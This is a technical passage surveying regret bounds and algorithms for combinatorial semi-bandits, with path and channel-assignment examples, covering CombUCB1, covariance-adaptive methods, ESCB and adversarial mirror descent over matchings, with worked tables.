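Kveton and colleagues prove their lower bound for a problem in which all bad routes have the same gap. They leave open whether the upper bound is tight for other patterns of gaps.

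### The grid experiment

Kveton and colleagues also tested CombUCB1 on overlapping paths. They used a square grid with g links along each side. Each path runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The grid has 2g(g + 1) links, and each path uses m = 2g of them. Links along the left and bottom edges succeed with probability 0.5 + σ/2 and all others with probability 0.5 − σ/2, so the best path follows those two edges.

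They ran the algorithm for 100,000 rounds while varying g and σ. Regret grew in proportion to 1/σ and to the number of links, which is roughly proportional to g². The upper bound for this grid, which is below 4,272g² ln T / σ plus a constant, depends on g and σ in the same way.

Regret grows more slowly than g³, even though d grows like g² and m like g, because most links far from the best path belong only to paths with large gaps. At most 2(i − 1) links have Δₑ = iσ, so the sum of 1/Δₑ grows like g instead of g². The experiment thus supports the version of the bound with a separate gap for each link. It doesn't test the worst case, because the links in the grid succeed or fail independently.

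### Independent links and links that fail together

On a route with independent links, a lucky result on one link often offsets an unlucky result on another. If all the links depend on the same weather, their errors have the same sign and add up. Let σ² now stand for the variance of one link's reward and γ for the correlation between any two links on a route. The variance of the route's total is

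mσ²(1 + γ(m − 1)),

which rises from mσ² for independent links to m²σ² for identical ones. For normally distributed rewards, ruling out a bad route takes about 2 ln T / Δ² trials multiplied by this variance.

Degenne and Perchet turned this into a lower bound in *Combinatorial semi-bandit with known covariance* (2016). They considered d/m independent routes with normally distributed rewards and a gap of Δ for every bad route. For every consistent algorithm,

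lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ (1 + γ(m − 1)) · 2σ²(d − m)/Δ.

With σ² = 1/4, the variance of a fair coin flip, the five-route example gives:

| Correlation γ | Variance of a route's total | Coefficient of ln T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 80 |

The coefficient for identical links is 80, almost the same as the 79 obtained above for rewards of 0 and 1. For independent links it is smaller by a factor of m, which gives 20 here.

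CombUCB1 cannot exploit this difference because it adds the links' margins as if all the errors had the same sign. If the links were independent, half that margin would be enough for the route with a total of 1.49, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(4 × 0.37²) = 0.74.

OLS-UCB, the algorithm that Degenne and Perchet propose, computes one margin for the whole path. It requires a matrix Γ, known in advance, that bounds how strongly the links' errors can vary together. Apart from a small correction, the square of the margin is proportional to

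Σᵢⱼ nᵢⱼΓᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ),

summed over all pairs of links i and j on the path, including each link paired with itself. Here nᵢ counts the observations of link i, and nᵢⱼ counts the rounds in which the operator observed both links. The expression estimates the variance of the path's total. If links are independent, only the terms with i = j remain.

The regret bound of OLS-UCB is of order

ln T · Σᵢ (Γᵢᵢ/Δᵢ) · ((1 − γ)(log m)² + γm),

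where γ is now the largest correlation that Γ allows between links on the same path, and Δᵢ is the smallest gap of any bad path containing link i. For independent links, the factor m shrinks to (log m)². On the grid, this guarantee grows only like g(log g)², apart from terms that do not grow with T, whereas CombUCB1's measured regret grew like g². That growth therefore seems to reflect CombUCB1's wide margins more than the difficulty of the problem.

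Degenne and Perchet ran OLS-UCB on five disjoint paths, varying m and γ and averaging over 1,000 runs. Regret rose linearly with γ, which supports their conjecture that the true upper bound contains the same factor, 1 + γ(m − 1), as the lower bound. But the lower bound also uses disjoint paths, so the experiment provides no evidence about overlapping paths.

The smaller margins also make the search harder. CombUCB1 gives each link a number, and an ordinary path-finding routine can find the path with the largest sum. The OLS-UCB margin involves a square root over the whole path, so it does not split into one number per link, and Degenne and Perchet had no efficient way to find the path with the highest index.

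### Learning the correlations

An operator rarely knows the correlations in advance. One who knows only the range of the rewards must allow for γ = 1 and therefore gets the worst-case bound, as Perrault, Perchet and Valko point out in *Covariance-adapting algorithm for semi-bandits with application to sparse outcomes* (2026, first presented in 2020).

They also object to using the largest correlation as a summary. Suppose the links on a route come in identical pairs that are independent of each other. Then γ = 1, although each link is correlated with only one other. In the example, the variance of a route's total is 2, twice the value for independent links and half the value for identical ones. Pairing only doubles the variance however long the route is, while the bound with γ = 1 allows for a factor of m.

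Their third objection is that rare events can require entries of Γ far above the variance, because the entries must control the whole distribution of the errors. A reward that equals 1 with probability 1/n has a variance of about 1/n, but the corresponding entry of Γ must be at least about 1/(2 ln n). For n = 1,000, the variance is about 0.001 and the entry must be at least about 0.07.

Perrault and colleagues therefore state their lower bound in terms of the true covariances. For disjoint routes with normally distributed rewards and equal gaps, it is

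lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ (2/Δ) · (sum of the variances of the bad routes' totals).

This holds for any covariance matrix and gives a coefficient of 40 for the routes made of identical pairs. The algorithm estimates the covariances from pairs of links observed in the same round. Its regret matches the lower bound asymptotically, up to logarithmic factors, provided no covariance is negative. The analysis counts negative covariances as zero, so its regret bound is no smaller when errors tend to cancel.

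*Towards Efficient and Optimal Covariance-Adaptive Algorithms for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Zhou, Gaillard and colleagues, 2024) identifies a mistake in earlier minimax analyses. Degenne and Perchet had derived a bound of order √(T ln T) by splitting the paths at a gap ε, as in the analysis of CombUCB1, but they overlooked a term proportional to 1/Δ² in their gap-dependent bound. This term is constant for a fixed gap, but in the minimax argument the gap shrinks as T grows. Balancing εT against 1/ε² yields only a bound of order T^(2/3). The algorithm of Perrault and colleagues has the same problem.

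Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, OLS-UCB-C, avoids the 1/Δ² term and has a minimax bound that grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. They also state a lower bound for disjoint routes: for any algorithm, some choice of means gives regret of at least √(TV)/8, where V is the sum of the variances of the routes' totals. With σ² = 1/4, this is √(dT)/16 for independent links and √(mdT)/16 for identical ones. Their proof is valid if all the routes' totals have the same variance. If the variances differ, one step replaces their average with the smallest variance, which increases the bound, whereas a valid step would have to decrease it.

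Independence between rewards does not always remove the factor √m from the minimax rate, even though the upper bound of Zhou and colleagues for independent rewards is of order √(dT), with powers of ln T left out. Suppose the learner must pick one base arm from each of m groups, as in the lower bound for matroids, with d/m arms per group and independent rewards. Each group has a worst-case regret of order √(dT/m), and the sum is of order √(mdT). This is compatible with the upper bound because that bound is asymptotic, and for fixed m the omitted powers of ln T eventually exceed √m. On disjoint routes, independence does save a factor of √m, since the learner chooses only one total at a time.

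Estimating covariances also takes more computation. OLS-UCB-C uses a simple formula for each path's index but must evaluate it for every feasible path in every round. This is easy for five disjoint routes but impractical for a large network with overlapping paths. Zhou and colleagues offer a faster alternative, COS-V, which draws a random value for each link and passes the values to an ordinary oracle. It estimates variances but not covariances, so its bound still allows for the worst possible correlation.

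### Removing the last logarithm

CombUCB1's minimax bound has a factor of √(ln T) that is missing from the lower bound. Audibert and colleagues had already reached the rate √(mdT) with a method that also handles arbitrarily changing rewards but is not always fast to compute. Kveton and colleagues expected that CombUCB1 could reach this rate with different margins, like those MOSS uses to remove the factor when only one arm is chosen per round.

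Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, carried out this idea for one class of problems. Their algorithm, CMOSS, replaces the margin with

√(ln⁺(1/(δn)) / n), where δ = d/(mT).

Here n is the number of observations of the base arm, and ln⁺ is the logarithm with negative values set to zero. The margin reaches zero when n = mT/d, the average number of observations per base arm if the learner always picks m of them. Arms observed more often than this get no bonus for uncertainty.

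The ln T in CombUCB1's bound comes from using margins wide enough that failures are too rare to matter. CMOSS allows more failures and bounds the average loss they cause. For each arm in the best set, the largest amount by which its index ever falls below its true mean is at most 4√δ in expectation. Even if all m arms caused such a loss in every round, the total would be of order m√δ · T = √(mdT). The full regret bound is of order (log m)²√(mdT).

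The result does not cover disjoint paths. Ye and colleagues assume independent rewards and let the learner choose any set of up to m base arms, as in the channel problem. Their proof uses this freedom to conclude that any arm CMOSS selects has an index at least as high as that of every arm it displaces from the best set. This doesn't hold for paths, because a link with a low index may be selected when it shares a path with three good ones. The algorithm also needs to know T in advance to set δ.

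In their experiments, the learner chose 10 of 30 base arms for 100,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over ten runs. The success rates were either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.5 and 0.6. Some tests drew them at random, and others used preferences from the review site Yelp, rescaled to the same ranges. CMOSS had less than half the regret of CombUCB1 (which Ye and colleagues call CUCB) on the random data and at least 40% less on the Yelp data. On the random data, the average computing time per round was:

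| Algorithm | Time per round (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| CombUCB1 | 57 |
| CMOSS | 67 |
| EXP3.M | 431 |
| HYBRID | 728 |

EXP3.M and HYBRID are designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily. HYBRID's bound has neither the ln T nor the (log m)² factor when m is at most d/2, but its regret in these tests was higher than CMOSS's.

The theorem alone does not explain the improvement over CombUCB1, because the new bound has no clear advantage at this scale, even before counting its large constants. With m = 10 and logarithms to base 2, as in the paper, (log m)² is 11, while √(ln T) is 3.4 after 100,000 rounds. CMOSS's narrower margins are a more likely explanation. For an arm with 10,000 observations at the end of the run, the margin is 0.015 in CMOSS and 0.042 in CombUCB1, a large difference when all the success rates lie within 0.1 of each other.

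CombUCB1 calls its oracle in every round. *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Oh, 2025) reduces the number of calls for arbitrary feasible sets, including paths. Its algorithm keeps using the same set until some base arm has enough new observations, then calls the oracle again. If the arm had x observations in its previous period, the next period lasts until it has at least 1 + √(xmT/d) new ones. With d = 20, m = 3 and T = 100,000, an arm triggers its first update after one observation and its next three after about 124, 1,365 and 4,526 more.

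Because the periods lengthen so quickly, the expected number of oracle calls is of order d log log(mT/d), compared with T for CombUCB1. The regret bound is √(mdT ln T) times log log(mT/d), so it keeps the √(ln T) factor that CMOSS removes. In simulations with 20 base arms and sets of three, the algorithm ran faster than CombUCB1 but had slightly higher regret.

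## Assigning users to channels from one central point

When users value the channels differently, the controller can't learn a channel's value to one user from another user's trial of it. It must learn a separate mean for each of the MK user-channel pairs, and it chooses among matchings. Gai and colleagues study this problem for cognitive radio, where "secondary" users transmit on licensed channels when the licence holders are not using them. A channel's value depends on where the user is. In their simplest example, two secondary users are each near the licence holder of a different channel, so each user does better on the channel whose licence holder is near the other user.

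### A new matching in every round

Their policy, Learning with Linear Rewards (LLR), gives each pair the index

(average reward of the pair so far) + √((M + 1) ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the controller has used the pair. It then runs the Hungarian algorithm, a standard polynomial-time method for finding the matching with the highest total.

Write Δmax for the gap of the worst matching. The regret of LLR is at most

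(4M³(M + 1)K ln T / Δ² + MK + (π²/3)M²K) · Δmax.

To prove this, Gai and colleagues count each suboptimal round against the pair in the chosen matching with the fewest observations. Once that pair has at least 4M²(M + 1) ln T / Δ² observations, so does every other pair in the matching, and twice the sum of their margins is at most Δ. Choosing a suboptimal matching then requires some average to be off by more than its margin. They add up the probability of such an error over every possible combination of observation counts for the pairs in the best and chosen matchings. In round t there are up to t^(2M) combinations, which is why the margin contains M + 1.

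CombUCB1 has a narrower margin, with 1.5 in place of M + 1, because its analysis treats each pair's count separately. With d = MK and m = M, its general bounds of order md ln T / Δ and √(mdT ln T) become

M²K ln T / Δ and M√(KT ln T).

The gap-dependent bound is smaller than LLR's by a factor of order M²Δmax/Δ. One factor of M comes from the narrower margin and another from dividing each mistake among the pairs that caused it. The remaining factor, Δmax/Δ, comes from counting the actual regret of each mistake instead of the largest possible regret.

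Gai and colleagues simulated LLR and compared it with UCB1 applied to whole matchings. The table gives regret divided by ln T after two million rounds.

| | Pairs | Matchings | LLR | UCB1 on matchings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 users, 7 channels | 28 | 840 | 164 | 2,444 |
| 5 users, 9 channels | 45 | 15,120 | 345 | 24,893 |

The original table labels these figures as regret, but they make sense only as regret divided by ln T, as in the accompanying plots. In the smaller system the largest gap is 2.2, and UCB1's margin is still 2.4 after five plays of a matching. UCB1 would therefore have to play each of the 840 matchings about six times, which alone would add about 4,700 to the regret.

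LLR's advantage grows from a factor of 15 to a factor of 72 as the number of matchings rises. For the smaller system, where Δ is 0.1, the theorem's coefficient of ln T is about two million, compared with 164 measured in the simulation. At this horizon, the theorem's bound exceeds the loss from using the worst matching in every round.

### Channels that stay busy for several rounds

The LLR guarantee holds even when rewards are dependent over time, provided that a pair's expected reward is the same whatever its earlier rewards were. Real channels often violate this condition, because a licence holder who is transmitting now is likely to still be transmitting in the next round. A Markov chain can represent this behaviour. Each pair has a state, such as busy or idle, that determines its reward, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.

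Gai, Krishnamachari and Liu (2010), in *On the Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem with Markovian Rewards*, consider the case where a pair's state changes only when the controller uses that pair. Their policy, MLMR, is the same as LLR except that a constant L replaces M + 1 in the margin. Successive rewards now resemble each other, so a given number of observations contains less information and the margin must be wider. The proof requires

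L ≥ (50 + 40M)θ²s²/ε,

where θ is the largest reward, s is the largest number of states and ε measures how quickly the slowest chain forgets its past. The regret is then of order M³KL · Δmax ln T / Δ². Since L itself has to grow in proportion to M, this is M⁴K, as for LLR. A controller who doesn't know θ, s or ε can let L increase slowly without limit, and the regret then grows only slightly faster than ln T.

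For simulations with two users and four resources, the theorem required L = 303. The simulations also included L = 2, for which there is no guarantee. The table shows how often each user got the resource that the best matching assigns to it.

| Gap Δ | L | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1706 | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1706 | 303 | 89% | 85% |
| 0.0091 | 2 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.0091 | 303 | 35% | 48% |

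The smaller constant did much better in both cases. Gai and colleagues caution that it may appear safe only because the runs in which it fails are rare.

Licence holders transmit whether or not the controller is using their channel, so a more realistic model lets the state of every user-channel pair keep changing even when the pair is not in use. The state the controller observes when it returns to a pair then depends on how long ago it last used that pair, and therefore on the policy, so averaging all observations could give a biased estimate.

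The policy CLRMR, from Gai, Krishnamachari and Liu (2011), in *Online Learning for Combinatorial Network Optimization with Restless Markovian Rewards*, avoids the bias by discarding some of the data. It fixes a reference state for each pair and works in blocks, with one matching per block:

1. Use the matching until all its pairs are in their reference states at the same time.
2. Keep using it, now recording the rewards, until all the pairs are in their reference states again.
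3. End the block, update the averages and choose a new matching.

Each recorded stretch begins and ends in the same state, so the stretches for any one pair, joined together, look like one uninterrupted run of its chain. The controller still stores only two numbers per pair, and the regret grows like ln T when L is large enough.

Gai and colleagues describe this regret as polynomial in the number of pairs, but their bound also contains the factor 1/Π, where Π is the smallest long-run probability of any joint state of the pairs in a matching. The chains are independent, so a joint probability is the product of M separate ones. Even with two states per pair, 1/Π is at least 2^M, so the bound is exponential in the number of users. For ten users whose pairs are busy half the time, the recording stage of one block lasts 1,024 rounds on average.

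Both Markovian papers measure regret against the best fixed matching. A controller who knew the Markov chains could often do better by moving users away from channels that had just become busy. Gai and colleagues leave regret against that stronger benchmark as an open problem.

### The least a controller has to find out

How much of the M²K in CombUCB1's bound is unavoidable? Combes and colleagues proved a lower bound for any collection of feasible sets of equal size, assuming Bernoulli rewards that are independent across base arms and a unique best set. For matchings, let x_π ln T be the number of times the controller uses a suboptimal matching π, and let Δ_π be its gap. The regret is then ln T times

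Σ_π x_π Δ_π.

The lower bound is the smallest value of this sum that still leaves the controller with enough evidence. Let μ stand for the true mean of a pair. Consider an alternative set of means λ that agrees with the truth on every pair in the best matching but makes some other matching better. The controller cannot detect this difference by using the best matching. It must use other pairs often enough that

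Σ z · kl(μ, λ) ≥ 1,

where the sum is over all pairs and z is the total of x_π over the suboptimal matchings that contain the pair. This must hold for every such alternative. Every consistent algorithm has regret of at least c ln T in the limit, where c is the solution of this minimization problem. With one user, the result reduces to the Lai-Robbins bound.

The constraints depend only on how many times each pair is observed, not on which matchings the observations come from, so the controller can test a given pair in the matchings that add the least regret.

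A method by Graves and Lai attains c asymptotically, so the bound is exact. But the method must solve the minimization problem in every round, and Combes and colleagues report that it seems to perform poorly over realistic horizons. The formula also doesn't directly show how c depends on M and K.

They therefore derived a weaker but explicit bound. Choose a family of suboptimal matchings in which no two share a pair outside the best matching. For each matching in the family, take the pairs it adds to the best matching and the average mean of the pairs it removes. Then find the largest divergence from the mean of an added pair to that average. The bound is

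c ≥ β · Σ (1 / largest divergence),

summed over the family. Here β is the smallest value, over all suboptimal matchings, of the gap divided by the number of added pairs.

When M = K, a suitable family consists of the matchings in which two users exchange channels and the others keep theirs. Each of these M(M − 1)/2 matchings adds two pairs that appear in no other exchange. For the three-agent example, β is 0.133 and the three largest divergences are 0.38, 0.25 and 0.43, so c is at least 1.19. This corresponds to a regret of about 11 at T = 10,000. The coefficient in CombUCB1's upper bound for the same table is about 25,000.

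We can find c exactly if every pair in the best matching has mean a and every other pair has the same lower mean b. Using a pair outside the best matching then costs a − b, whichever matching it appears in. To rule out an exchange between two users, the controller needs ln T / kl(b, a) observations, divided between the two new pairs. Adding up the exchanges gives

c = M(M − 1)(a − b) / (2 kl(b, a)).

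Longer chains of exchanges need no extra trials, because the same observations already rule them out. The gap is Δ = 2(a − b), and for a = 0.5 the divergence is at most 4(a − b)², so c is at least M(M − 1)/(4Δ). If there are more channels than users, a user can also move alone to an unused channel. These moves add M(K − M) terms, and the total is still of order MK/Δ. Boursier and Perchet accordingly give a lower bound of MK ln T / Δ for assignment, which they state only for some instances.

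### Why the M²K lower bound does not carry over

Kveton and colleagues showed that CombUCB1's general bound is tight by proving a lower bound on paths that share no links, with a single random reward for all the links on a path. The set of all matchings has a different structure, so their proof does not establish M²K ln T / Δ as a lower bound for assignment.

With five users and five channels, rotating every user by the same number of places gives five matchings, no two of which share a user-channel pair. This is the kind of family the proof needs. Suppose the pairs within a rotation share one random reward, with mean 0.5 in the best rotation and 0.4 in the others. A controller that could use only whole rotations would have to try each of the four worse ones about ln T / 0.0201 times. Each trial would add 0.5 to the regret, for a total of about 99 ln T.

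A controller that can use any matching can learn with less regret by starting from the best rotation and having two users exchange channels. The new matching contains one pair from each of two bad rotations and adds only 0.2 to the regret. Because all pairs in a rotation have the same reward, those two observations provide as much information as trying both rotations in full. Two kinds of exchange cover all four bad rotations, and the regret falls by a factor of M, to about 20 ln T. The gap is now 0.2, since an exchange is the next best matching, and with that gap the disjoint-path formula (d − m)m/(4Δ) would give 125.

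The disjoint-path formula also fails when rewards are independent. In one simulation by Combes and colleagues, with M = K = 5, the pairs in the best matching have mean 0.7 and the others have mean 0.5. The exact coefficient is 22.9, but the formula gives 62.5, which cannot be a lower bound because some algorithms attain 22.9.

The proof for disjoint paths therefore does not establish an M²K lower bound for assignment. If rewards can be correlated in any way, the M²K upper bound for matchings is still a factor of M larger than the MK lower bound.

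### Every user searching every channel

The minimax rate is less uncertain. If each user faced a K-armed bandit alone, the worst-case regret would be of order √(KT) per user and M√(KT) in total, which matches CombUCB1's bound except for a factor of √(ln T). But one user's choice of channel restricts the others, so the argument needs a construction in which these conflicts don't matter.

Giving each user its own K/M channels and making all other user-channel pairs worthless would remove the conflicts. Each user would then have regret of order √(KT/M), for a total of order √(MKT), which is too small by a factor of √M.

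To obtain the full rate, the construction must make every user search all the channels while leaving enough channels for each user to have a favourite. It divides the channels into M groups of about 10 ln(MT) channels each and independently picks a random favourite group for each user. The user's mean reward is 0.5 + ρ on every channel in that group and 0.5 elsewhere. On average, each group is the favourite of one user, and the probability that more users favour a group than it has channels is negligible for every group. The best matching can therefore give every user a channel from their favourite group, and each round adds ρ to the regret for every user assigned a channel outside it.

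Suppose some algorithm had total regret far below M√(MT) on such problems. The regret of a randomly chosen user would then be far below √(MT) on average. A player facing an ordinary bandit with M arms could take that user's place, with one arm for each group, and simulate the rewards of everyone else. The simulated users' favourites are independent of the player's, so they give no information about which arm is the player's best. The player's regret would then be far below the minimax lower bound for M arms, which is of order √(MT), so no such algorithm can exist.

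The regret is therefore at least of order M√(MT) on some instance. The construction uses K ≈ 10M ln(MT) channels, so this bound is within a logarithmic factor of M√(KT). With N users and channels in total, the rate is N^(3/2)√T up to logarithmic factors. The bound is proved directly for matchings rather than derived from a bound for paths.

The rewards in this construction are independent, so assuming independence cannot improve the worst-case rate for matchings by more than logarithmic factors. On disjoint paths, the same assumption improves the rate by a factor of √m. The matching rate is also consistent with a gap-dependent bound of order MK ln T / Δ. If M users each search K channels with a gap of δ, their total regret is of order MK/δ, ignoring logarithms, and setting δ = √(K/T) gives M√(KT).

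### Algorithms that use independence

For a fixed instance, independence can reduce regret considerably. ESCB, the algorithm that Combes and colleagues propose, exploits it much as OLS-UCB does, with one margin for the whole matching in place of a sum of separate margins. In its simpler version, the index is

(sum of the pairs' averages) + √((f(t)/2) · Σ 1/n), with f(t) = ln t + 4M ln ln t,

where the sum is over the pairs in the matching and n is the number of observations of each pair. The algorithm uses the matching with the highest index.

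The regret of ESCB is at most

16M^(3/2)K f(T)/Δ + 4M⁴K/Δ² + a term that depends only on M.

The leading term is smaller than CombUCB1's by a factor of order √M. In the main part of the proof, a mistake requires Σ 1/n to be at least Δ²/(2f(T)). This is possible only in two situations:

- At least √M of the pairs have at most 4M f(T)/Δ² observations.
- Some pair has at most 4√M f(T)/Δ² observations.

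In the first situation, each mistake adds an observation to at least √M such pairs, so such mistakes can occur at most 4M^(3/2)K f(T)/Δ² times. The same limit applies in the second situation. Multiplying by the loss per round and allowing for matchings with different gaps gives the constant 16.

Boursier and Perchet give a better bound for ESCB, of order (log M)²MK ln T / Δ. The original ESCB paper proves only the version with √M in place of (log M)². The (log M)² factor appears in Degenne and Perchet's analysis of OLS-UCB, which has a very similar index when rewards are independent.

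A second version of ESCB replaces the square root with a KL divergence. Its index for each matching is the largest total that the true means could have without contradicting the data too strongly, meaning that Σ n · kl(average, mean) is at most f(t). This index can be computed with a simple one-dimensional search and is never larger than the first version's.

Combes and colleagues tested both versions with five users and five channels. The divergence version had the lowest regret of all the algorithms tested and came close to the lower bound. With means of 0.7 and 0.5, the square-root version did almost as well, and both versions had much lower regret than CombUCB1 and LLR. With means of 0.95 and 0.3, the square-root version did clearly worse, because its margin is designed for rewards that vary as much as a fair coin flip.

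These tests used ln t in place of f(t), which narrows the margin in ESCB. After 10,000 rounds, a matching of five pairs with 100 observations each has a total margin of 1.86 in CombUCB1. In ESCB, the margin is 1.16 with the full f(t) and 0.48 with ln t. The regret theorem does not cover the ln t version.

The main obstacle to using ESCB, as with OLS-UCB, is computation. The Hungarian algorithm cannot find the matching with the highest index, so the controller has to compute an index for every matching in every round. There are 120 matchings for five users and five channels, and about 3.6 million for ten of each.

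Combes and colleagues suggest a variant, EPOCH-ESCB, that evaluates the indices only occasionally. At the start of each epoch it uses the matching with the highest index. For the rest of the epoch it uses the matching with the highest averages, which the Hungarian algorithm can find. If the two matchings coincide at the start of an epoch, that epoch is twice as long as the previous one; otherwise it lasts one round. In the simulations its regret almost matched that of the square-root version, and the number of index computations seemed to grow like ln T. Combes and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for it, and each index computation still covers every matching.

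Thompson sampling avoids the search because the controller runs the Hungarian algorithm on random values it draws for the pairs. The draws are independent, so their errors partly cancel when summed over a matching. When the pairs have similar counts, the sum varies by an amount that grows like √M, much like the margin in ESCB, but the algorithm still handles only one number per pair. Boursier and Perchet credit Wang and Chen (2018) with a regret bound of order (log M)²MK ln T / Δ for this method. Perrault and others (2020) extended it to rewards with any fixed correlation.

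Even a bound of order MK/Δ may not be the best possible for a given table of means. Boursier and Perchet report that Cuvelier and others (2021) found an efficient algorithm that is asymptotically optimal for many combinatorial problems with independent rewards, including this one. The leading constant in its regret is the solution of a minimization problem and has no explicit formula in terms of M and K.

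| Algorithm | Rewards within a round | Leading term of the regret bound | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | Any correlation | M⁴K · Δmax ln T / Δ² | One run of the Hungarian algorithm |
| CombUCB1 | Any correlation | M²K ln T / Δ | One run of the Hungarian algorithm |
| ESCB, 2015 analysis | Independent | M^(3/2)K ln T / Δ | An index for every matching |
| Thompson sampling | Independent | (log M)²MK ln T / Δ | One run of the Hungarian algorithm |
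| Cuvelier and others | Independent | Optimal, no explicit formula | Polynomial |

### One number per user and one per channel

All these algorithms treat the MK means as unrelated, but the means sometimes have a simpler structure. Suppose user i's messages are worth uᵢ each and channel k delivers a message with probability vₖ, whoever sends it. The mean reward of the pair is then uᵢvₖ, so the table of means has rank one and depends on only M + K numbers.

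The best matching is also easy to describe: the user with the most valuable messages gets the most reliable channel, the next user gets the next channel, and so on. If users i and j have channels k and l in the right order, exchanging them loses

(uᵢ − uⱼ)(vₖ − vₗ),

which is never negative. The controller therefore needs only the two rankings, and an error matters little when either the two users or the two channels are nearly equal. Any user's trial of a channel now helps to rank it for everyone, as in the case where all users value the channels alike.

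Sentenac and others (2021) study matching bandits with this structure and show that regret can grow with the number of users and channels instead of the number of user-channel pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The assumption is strong because it requires all users to rank the channels in the same order. The three-agent example violates it because A and B do best on task 1, but C does best on task 2.

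## Assignment when rewards can change arbitrarily

Averages of past rewards predict future rewards well only while the future resembles the past. *First-order regret bounds for combinatorial semi-bandits* (Neu, 2015) describes a network operator who matches users to channels while traffic and other outside conditions change the quality of every matching in ways that are hard to model statistically. The standard approach is to assume nothing about the rewards except their range. An adversary chooses a value for every agent-resource pair in every round, and the planner's guarantee must hold for any values it chooses.

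Work on this problem uses losses between 0 and 1 in place of rewards. If a loss is 1 minus a reward, a matching's total loss is M minus its total reward, so the regret is the same either way. Write ℓₜ(π) for the total loss of matching π in round t, and πₜ for the matching the planner uses. The regret is

R(T) = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(πₜ)] − min_π E[Σₜ ℓₜ(π)].

The benchmark is the best single matching over the whole run. This benchmark can be weak. If two matchings take turns having zero loss and high loss, a planner who always uses the same one has no regret but loses far more than a planner who switches to whichever has zero loss. The benchmark also uses the losses that actually occurred, even if the adversary would have reacted differently to a planner who never changed matchings.

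### Why the planner has to randomize

UCB rules are deterministic, so an adversary who knows the rule can work out the next matching and give each of its M pairs a loss of 1 and every other pair a loss of 0. The planner then loses M in every round. Each pair belongs to exactly one of the K rotations of the agents through the resources, so the losses of all the rotations add up to M per round, and the best rotation has a total loss of at most MT/K over T rounds. The regret is therefore at least MT(1 − 1/K), which is linear in T.

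A planner who draws the matching at random avoids this, provided the adversary sets the losses before the draw. The adversary may know the probabilities used in the draw.

Randomizing also lets the planner estimate losses it doesn't observe, using a method called importance weighting. If the planner uses a pair with probability x, it records the pair's loss divided by x when the pair is in the chosen matching, and 0 otherwise. For a pair with probability 0.2 and loss 0.6, the estimate is 3 one time in five and 0 the rest of the time, which averages to 0.6. A single estimate can be far off, but the errors have mean zero and tend to cancel over many rounds.

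### A fractional assignment and its lottery

Audibert and colleagues use these estimates in an algorithm called online stochastic mirror descent (OSMD). For assignment, the planner keeps a table with one entry per pair, the probability of using that pair. Each row sums to 1 and each column to at most 1. The table starts with 1/K everywhere, and each round has five steps:

1. Split the table into a lottery over matchings that uses each pair with the probability in the table.
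2. Draw a matching from the lottery and use it.
3. Estimate the losses by importance weighting.
4. Reduce the entries of pairs with positive estimated losses.
5. Replace the result with the nearest table that has valid row and column sums. This is the projection.

The Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that the first step is possible. It states that any square table of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of matchings. If there are more resources than agents, dummy agents can make the table square. Suppose the current table for three agents and three tasks is:

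| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Take any matching whose entries are all positive, such as A2, B1, C3. Its smallest entry is 0.5, so it gets probability 0.5 in the lottery. Subtracting 0.5 from its three entries leaves a table whose rows and columns all sum to 0.5. The theorem applies to that table too, after rescaling, so there is another matching to take out. Every subtraction brings at least one entry to zero, and here the process ends after four:

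| Matching | Probability | Entries that reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| A2, B1, C3 | 0.5 | A2, C3 |
| A1, B3, C2 | 0.3 | A1, B3 |
| A3, B1, C2 | 0.1 | B1, C2 |
| A3, B2, C1 | 0.1 | A3, B2, C1 |

B1 appears in the first and third matchings, with total probability 0.6, as the table requires.

Suppose the planner draws A2, B1, C3 and only B has a loss, which is 0.6. The estimate for B1 is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and all the others are 0. In the simplest version of OSMD, step 4 multiplies each entry by exp(−η × estimate), where η is a learning rate. With η = 0.1, the entry for B1 falls from 0.6 to 0.543. This version measures distance by relative entropy, and for a square table the projection amounts to rescaling the rows and columns in turn until they all sum to 1. The projection brings B1 to 0.587. The entries for A1 and B3 rise from 0.3 to 0.309, while A2 and C3 fall slightly because they can be assigned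 alongside B1.

The regret of this version is at most

M ln K / η + ηMKT/2.

The first term is the regret from moving from the uniform table to the best matching, which takes longer when η is small. The second comes from noise in the estimates. A rarely used pair has very large estimates, but the analysis multiplies the squared estimate by the pair's probability x, and the expected product is the squared loss, which is at most 1. Each of the MK pairs therefore adds at most η/2 per round. The best choice of η gives a bound of M√(2KT ln K).

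For ten agents, ten tasks and 10,000 rounds, OSMD's regret bound is about 6,800, while the largest possible loss is 100,000. CombUCB1's minimax bound for the same problem is weaker, at about 450,000, even though it assumes fixed means.

Audibert and colleagues remove the factor √(ln K) by changing the update. Step 4 adds η times the estimate to 1/√x, where x is the pair's entry, and the projection uses a matching distance. The bound becomes 2M√(2KT). Its constant is larger, so the bound is smaller only with 55 or more resources.

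The rate M√(KT) is also a lower bound for matchings, up to logarithmic factors. An adversary can draw rewards at random, so the construction with K ≈ 10M ln(MT) channels, in which every user searches every channel, applies here too.

### What each kind of feedback is worth

With full information, the planner runs mirror descent on the true losses and needs no estimates. For feasible sets of a fixed size m, the minimax rates are:

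| Feedback | Feasible sets of size m | Assignment | Ten agents, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | m√(T log(d/m)) | M√(T ln K) | 15√T |
| Semi-bandit | √(mdT) | M√(KT) | 32√T |
| Full-bandit | m^(3/2)√(dT) | M²√(KT) | 316√T |

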